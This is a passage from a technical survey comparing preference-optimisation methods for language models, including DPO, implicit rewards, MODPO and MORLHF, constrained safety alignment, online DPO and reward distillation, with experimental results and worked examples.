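Most of the improvement was in engagement, which a language model judged after calibration on human ratings. Trained reward models scored the chat responses. On a third task, programming tutoring, MAH-DPO was more engaging than MODPO (0.451 against 0.360) but less accurate (0.689 against 0.705).

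MAH-DPO's advantage over MODPO also shrank in a test restricted to pairs on which helpfulness and honesty disagreed. MAH-DPO scored 0.612 for helpfulness and 0.353 for honesty, while MODPO scored 0.613 and 0.339. Ordinary DPO on the pooled labels scored 0.340 and 0.073, far below the untrained model's 0.580 and 0.304. In this test, separating the objectives therefore mattered much more than which method was used to separate them.

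Each head also defines its own implicit reward, so MAH-DPO could in principle score each objective separately. Shen and colleagues' main experiments evaluate the text generated with the heads, not the accuracy of these implicit rewards. The scores might be less independent than those from separate policies, because changing the shared network for one objective alters every head's implicit reward.

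### Self-labelling with the implicit reward

An implicit reward can also label new responses, as a reward model does. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called DICE. A DPO-trained policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and its implicit reward is used to pick the best and the worst. Another round of DPO then trains on these pairs, with the current policy as the reference model.

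DICE makes two important adjustments. It subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward, set so that winners and losers are about equally long. Without the penalty, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. It also mixes the new pairs with some of the original human preference data, so that the policy does not learn only from its own judgments. A half-and-half mixture worked best for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

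Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs reduced Zephyr's win rate to 5.0%. The length penalty accounted for much of DICE's gain. In a one-round test on new pairs alone, Zephyr reached 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it.

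Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time and the explicit reward 62.4%. Lin and colleagues had found that explicit rewards gave better labels, but they used a different model and measured the trained policy's win rate instead of agreement on labels. Neither result shows which kind of reward gives better labels in general.

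DICE adds no new information about what people prefer. If labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model using the implicit reward, and training found the optimum, the round after the first DPO policy π₁ would produce a policy proportional to π₁² / π₀. Halving β in the first round would have produced the same policy. DICE departs from this ideal case because it always chooses the best and worst responses, penalises length and reuses human data. The calculation may still help explain why the gains stop, and Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

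With several objectives, self-labelling would also preserve their original weighting. A policy trained at equal weights labels new responses according to those weights, so the new pairs cannot be used to train for a different weighting. A developer with one policy per objective could use each policy to label the same responses for its own objective.

### Scoring individual steps

Some tasks need scores for parts of a response, such as the steps of a mathematical solution. A process reward model supplies them, but training one usually requires labels for individual steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that an implicit reward can score steps after training only on labels for whole responses. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward can be added up as far as any point in the text. The running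 total up to that point is

β log(π(text so far) / π₀(text so far)) = β log E[exp(r / β)]

where r is the implicit reward of the finished response, and E is the average over the ways in which the reference model might complete the text. The formula holds because averaging π / π₀ over the reference model's continuations gives the same ratio for the text so far. The running total lies between the average reward of the possible completions, which it approaches when β is large, and the highest one, which it approaches when β is small. A step's score is the change that it makes to the running total.

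Yuan, Li and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of 64 solutions to math problems. Their models did better than a method that labels each step by completing the solution many times from that point. That method needed about 39 times as much computation as training on whole responses.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of scoring into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. A separate language model supplies the implicit reward for each token. This model starts as a copy of the policy and keeps learning from the policy's new solutions, which are labeled by an automatic check of each final answer. The policy's training combines the token rewards with the result of that check.

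After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning on final results alone. It reached the same training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps. Cui and colleagues found that it was essential to keep updating the reward model. PRIME avoids a separate stage of reward-model training but still keeps a separate reward model in memory. For objectives such as helpfulness, which have no automatic check, a developer would need another source of labels for new responses.

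The formula for the running total holds for any two language models, so it does not guarantee that the step scores are right. Training on whole responses constrains only the final total. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 for a solution's three steps add up to 3, but so do scores of 5, −4 and 2. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, address this by dividing the running total by the number of tokens and training the result, at every token, to predict whether the final answer will be correct. A correct early step in a failed solution still receives a negative label, but over many solutions the labels reflect how often a particular beginning leads to success.

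With Qwen3-0.6B, the method scored 39.1 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution. A DPO implicit reward scored 27.8, and Yuan, Li and colleagues' approach scored 25.4. The method's advantage was much smaller in choosing among finished solutions, where its accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 25.1% for the DPO reward and 26.3% for Yuan, Li and colleagues' approach. An implicit reward that ranks whole responses fairly well can therefore still be poor at identifying which part of a response is wrong.

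## Reward-model and direct methods compared on the same objectives

Training without a reward model usually also means training without fresh responses for it to score. Several experiments keep the objectives fixed and change the use of a reward model, the use of fresh responses, or both. Most of the differences in results are modest, and they do not all favour the same method.

### MODPO against MORLHF

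Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with several objectives. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with a reward-model method and with a direct method, using the same 10,000 BeaverTails examples. In the controlled version, they used two published reward models both to label the examples and to score the trained models' responses to the held-out 5% of the prompts.

Zhou and colleagues set the helpfulness weight to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with β at 0.1 and again at 0.5. They tested every model each tenth of an epoch and plotted the checkpoints that lay on a front. They also compared KL divergence from the reference model, because a slightly higher score may not justify a much larger divergence.

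MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy can be harmless by refusing, so reinforcement learning easily finds high-scoring responses on that objective. At β = 0.1, both methods gained about as much for a given KL divergence. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead, but its policies had moved somewhat further from the reference model, which may explain part of that lead. MODPO also had the better front when Zhou and colleagues trained on the original human labels at β = 0.1 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

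In question answering, each policy was trained on overall quality and one of relevance, factuality or completeness. The weight on quality was 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1, and β was 0.5. MODPO did better than MORLHF on all three combinations, especially those with relevance and factuality. Zhou and colleagues suspect that MORLHF's gradients were noisier for those two because their coarse +1 or −1 scores were mixed with a continuous quality score. But MODPO also did better with completeness, which has a continuous score. When they trained on relevance, factuality and quality together, MODPO led by a wide margin.

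Learned reward models graded these answers, so the results do not show which answers people would prefer. They do suggest that MORLHF lost because reinforcement learning optimised the reward scores poorly. MORLHF was trained on the same scores used to evaluate it, so errors in the reward models cannot explain its low scores. Best-of-n sampling also reached much higher scores with the same reward models. Better tuning of MORLHF might have closed the gap.

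In the safety experiment, MORLHF's reward models were linear layers on the starting model's representations, while MODPO learned helpfulness with the whole network. This difference may have contributed to MODPO's lead on helpfulness.

All these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and automatic judges. Most had two objectives and none had more than three. Zhou and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning. Others have had less success with MODPO. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which MODPO was of limited use for balancing objectives. It also trailed other methods in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Agnihotri and colleagues. The original result may therefore depend on how Zhou and colleagues tuned each method.

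Shi, Chen and colleagues also tested both MODPO and MORLHF, but on different tasks, so their results do not settle which is better. Their own method, multi-objective decoding, generally beat MORLHF on Reddit summaries but lost to it when balancing harmlessness against humour. On BeaverTails, MODPO did slightly better than multi-objective decoding.

### One constrained problem, with and without reward models

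*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner test of the scorer by comparing two methods on the same problem. MoCAN scores responses with reward models, while PeCAN uses the implicit rewards of DPO-trained policies. Both methods finish with DPO and use no reinforcement learning.

The problem is to maximise helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while raising the average safety score by at least b above the reference model's. Write r for the helpfulness score, g for the safety score and ḡ for the reference model's average safety. For any weight λ on safety, the best policy reweights the reference model by exp((r + λg) / β), as in DPO's derivation. The right λ is the non-negative number that minimises

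D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log E[exp((r(x, y) + λ(g(x, y) − ḡ − b)) / β)]

where E averages over the reference model's responses to a prompt. The slope of D is the best policy's average safety minus the required level. If the policy falls short, the slope is negative and a larger λ lowers D. D is also convex, so simple gradient descent finds the minimum. Dai and colleagues adjust the weight on harm while they train the policy, whereas Huang and colleagues find λ first and then train the policy once.

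In the serial-killer example, the refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and the full answer scores 2 and −1. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, its average safety score is 1. With β at 0.5 and no safety constraint, the best policy refuses only 1.8% of the time. If b is 1, average safety must rise from 1 to 2, so the policy must refuse 75% of the time, which requires a λ of 0.64.

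MoCAN works in four steps:

1. The reference model writes many responses to each prompt, and the two reward models score them.
2. Gradient descent on these scores finds λ.
3. For each training pair, the algorithm draws a winner at random from the Bradley-Terry model, with r + λg as the score.
4. DPO trains the policy on the resulting labels.

PeCAN first trains one policy for helpfulness and one for safety, each with DPO on human labels. It then follows the same steps, using each policy's implicit reward, β log(π / π₀), in place of r and g. The implicit reward lacks the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, but that part cancels because the constraint is on improvement over the reference model on the same prompts. It would not cancel if the developer set an absolute safety level.

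Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare its responses with the starting model's. MoCAN gave the best trade-off of the methods they tried, which included single-objective DPO and a model Dai and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. PeCAN was slightly worse than MoCAN, but Huang and colleagues plot the win rates as curves and give no figure for the difference.

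They attribute it to errors in PeCAN's implicit rewards, and partly to poor calibration. If a well-calibrated scorer gives a response an 80% chance of winning, people choose that response about 80% of the time. On held-out pairs, the reward models were better calibrated overall than the two DPO-trained policies. Calibration matters because both λ and the random labels depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If the safety gap in the example were estimated at 3 instead of 4, the policy would refuse 83% of the time, which is more cautious than the developer asked for. If it were estimated at 5, the policy would refuse 70% of the time, and true average safety would be 1.8, below the required 2.

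PeCAN's disadvantage relative to MoCAN may come partly from having less training data. MoCAN used reward models that Dai and colleagues had published, and these were probably trained on more preference comparisons than PeCAN's two policies were.

Reward models also let Huang and colleagues check whether a policy met its constraint. They predicted the safety gain for eight values of λ and trained a policy at each. Six predictions fell within the 95% interval of the measured gain, and the other two policies were safer than predicted. The same safety model made the predictions and the measurements, so the check tests the calculation, not whether people would find the responses safer. Estimating λ needed only about 600 prompts, but the estimate tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues did not run the check on PeCAN, which has no safety model to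 measure with.

### DPO against PPO on identical data

Larger comparisons exist for training on a single overall preference. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with DPO and with PPO on five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO used prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the average across six benchmark categories and the result for safety alone.

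| Training data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored higher than the direct method on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on that data made the model less safe with both methods, but less so with PPO.

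The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The type of label also made a difference. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 61.0 when the labels averaged separate scores for each aspect of a response, and 60.3 when they came from one overall score. This 0.7-point difference is as large as PPO's average advantage over DPO.

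A separate reward model can also be larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters, PPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks did not reliably predict the policy's performance. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a broader mixture of data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, against 61.0 for the original, but the policy trained with it had a slightly lower overall average, 61.6.

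An objective's name can also be a poor guide to what a reward model trained on it does well. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on harmlessness judged factuality and precise instruction following better than those trained on helpfulness, even though many developers would count both as parts of helpfulness.

### Why fresh responses might help

PPO and DPO differ in the scorer, the responses and the training algorithm, so Ivison and colleagues' results cannot show how much each difference contributed. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) removes the difference in algorithm by using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. Its experiments use Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. The offline version trains the policy on the original preference pairs, while the online version trains it on its own responses, using feedback from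 a reward model. That reward model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy and learns from the original pairs.

Online training usually performs better than offline training, and Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by Xu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and several others that found this result. It is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and the responses the policy generates add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same set of best solutions if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training is exact. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the solution.

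This holds even when the pairs cover few responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, nobody had judged C, so a reward model could give C any score. For each score, some DPO policy fits the labels equally well. With poor coverage, therefore, neither approach has a unique solution in theory, and any practical difference comes from which solution training reaches.

Swamy and colleagues found evidence that three explanations are incomplete: that online training stays closer to the reference model, that fresh samples make optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. The explanation that held up best in their tests is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has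 to search all the policies the network can express.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation holds in the two-token task that Shi, Song and colleagues constructed. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles does not contradict it, because that experiment tests how well a policy judges answers, while the explanation is about how well a policy writes them.

The starting model can matter as much as the method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO on HH-RLHF with a baseline called "direct reward", which presumably trains on a learned score. The table shows each model's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties.

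| Method | Starting point | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Instruction-tuned model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward | Instruction-tuned model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Instruction-tuned model | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | After supervised fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO did worse than the direct-reward baseline in three of the four comparisons but better on Qwen after supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that fine-tuning brought Qwen's own responses closer to those in the preference pairs, so the labels covered more of the kinds of responses it was likely to write. The results for Gemma show that fine-tuning is not always enough to make DPO the better method.

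### Fresh responses with a direct loss

Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), introduced by Gupta and colleagues, keeps the reward models and the fresh responses but drops reinforcement learning. At each training step, the algorithm draws random weights for the objectives and adds them to the start of the prompt. The policy then generates two responses. One reward model per objective scores both, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update. MO-ODPO therefore needs as many reward models as MORLHF, but it trains only one policy for all weights.

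Preference datasets for different objectives are usually separate, so the same response rarely has a label for every objective. Reward models solve this problem because a model trained on one dataset can score any response.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two small PaLM 2 models. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for dialogue, and quality and consistency with the source for summarisation. Like MO-ODPO, the most informative baseline puts the objective weights in the prompt and trains on newly generated responses, but it uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of the DPO loss. MO-ODPO achieved a better Pareto front than this baseline on both tasks.

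Gupta and colleagues had measured those fronts with the same reward models they used to train the policies, so they also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge 1,000 responses. They counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the baselines', and its lead was smallest over the reinforcement learning baseline. Averaging policies trained separately with online DPO gave higher scores on single objectives but worse trade-offs between them.

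The policy's behaviour depended on the distribution of the random weights. In dialogue, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. In summarisation, the policy hardly responded to the weights when most of those drawn were balanced.

MO-ODPO's main baselines all used reward models, so its results show that the DPO loss can replace reinforcement learning when reward models supply the labels, but not that developers can do without reward models.

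Two results from earlier sections help separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of fresh responses. Lin and colleagues compared labels, and DICE labels fresh responses with the policy's own implicit reward.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAN and PeCAN | Scorer, without fresh training responses | Reward models slightly better |
| Lin and colleagues' two labelling methods | Scorer, with fresh responses | Explicit reward somewhat better |
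| DICE and further DPO on the original pairs | Mainly fresh responses | Fresh responses much better |
| MO-ODPO and prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning | Training loss | MO-ODPO better |
| PPO and DPO in Ivison and colleagues' tests | Scorer, responses and loss | PPO better by 0.7 points |
| MODPO and MORLHF | Responses, loss and one of the scorers | MODPO equal or better |

The first two rows suggest that removing the explicit reward model makes results slightly worse by itself, because implicit rewards give less accurate labels. This does not always happen, since Chen, Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested labels for DICE. The larger difference in the third row suggests that stale responses are often the bigger problem, although much of DICE's gain comes from its length penalty. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because fresh responses need labels,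 and a reward model is the cheapest source of accurate ones.

MODPO did well against MORLHF despite training without newly generated responses. This may not be a true exception, because MODPO kept a reward model for one of the two objectives and MORLHF seems to have optimised its scores poorly.

### Reward distillation

MO-ODPO uses only the winner of each pair and discards the size of its lead. On the serial-killer prompt, the refusal wins at any helpfulness weight below two thirds, so weights of 0.1 and 0.6 give the same label. Reward distillation keeps the size of the lead. Let m be the difference between the weighted scores of two responses, and h the difference between their implicit rewards. The policy then minimises

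(h − m)²

averaged over pairs. Zhou and colleagues credit this approach to Fisch and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is titled *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, and to another group. It needs neither human labels on the pairs nor reinforcement learning, and it works on fixed or fresh responses.

The next table compares three ways of using a reward model's output to train a policy. With equal weights, the refusal scores 1 point higher than the full answer in the original example, and 19 points higher in the version where the full answer is disastrously harmful.

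| What the policy learns from | Refusal leads by 1 | Refusal leads by 19 |
|---|---|---|
| The winner, as in MO-ODPO | Refusal always wins, so a wider gap always lowers the loss | The same |
| A randomly drawn winner, as in MoCAN | Refusal wins 73% of the time, so the best gap is 1 | Refusal practically always wins, so the size of the lead is lost |
| The difference in scores, as in distillation | The best gap is 1 | The best gap is 19 |

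The version of MODPO with random labels does almost the same as distillation. Averaged over the two equally likely labels, its loss is

log(2 cosh((h − m) / 2))

which is close to log 2 + (h − m)² / 8 when h is near m. Both losses are therefore lowest at h = m. When h is far from m, MODPO's loss grows in proportion to the distance, so a pair with an extreme score has less influence than it would under the squared loss. On the other hand, each random label still pushes the policy one way or the other when h equals m, and these pushes cancel only over many pairs. The squared loss has no such noise.

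Zhou and colleagues describe the other groups' results with distillation as strong, but they tested only the random-label version themselves. Distillation copies the reward model's scores exactly, including their errors. If the reward model wrongly scores one response 19 points above another, distillation trains the policy towards that gap, while a label would record only which response won.

### What developers use, and what recent papers compare

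Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model first and then used it to give feedback on fresh responses. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own responses through reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues include Llama 3 as an example, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that Meta used DPO for Llama models. Both accounts can be right if a reward model chose or labeled the responses used for DPO. GRPO, the usual choice in recent work with several rewards, also trains on fresh responses. These accounts describe training in general and don't show how developers balance helpfulness against harmlessness in current products.

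Research on methods that train only on pairs has developed largely apart from this practice. Chen and colleagues compared RACO only with loss weighting and AMoPO, arguing that other methods are not directly comparable because they need fresh samples or do not produce a front. They left out MODPO, which needs no fresh samples, because, they said, AMoPO performs best among methods of its kind. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), another account of MOPO, reports that 1.3-billion-parameter models beat their baselines on every objective, but these models are very small by current standards.

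In published comparisons, RACO beat AMoPO, AMoPO beat MODPO, and MODPO matched or beat MORLHF. Together, these results give little reason to expect RACO to beat a well-tuned MORLHF run on the same pairs, because the comparisons used different setups. The first used summaries and safety prompts, the second used benchmarks of overall quality, and the third used a model from 2023 and a reinforcement learning baseline that reached much less reward than it could have.
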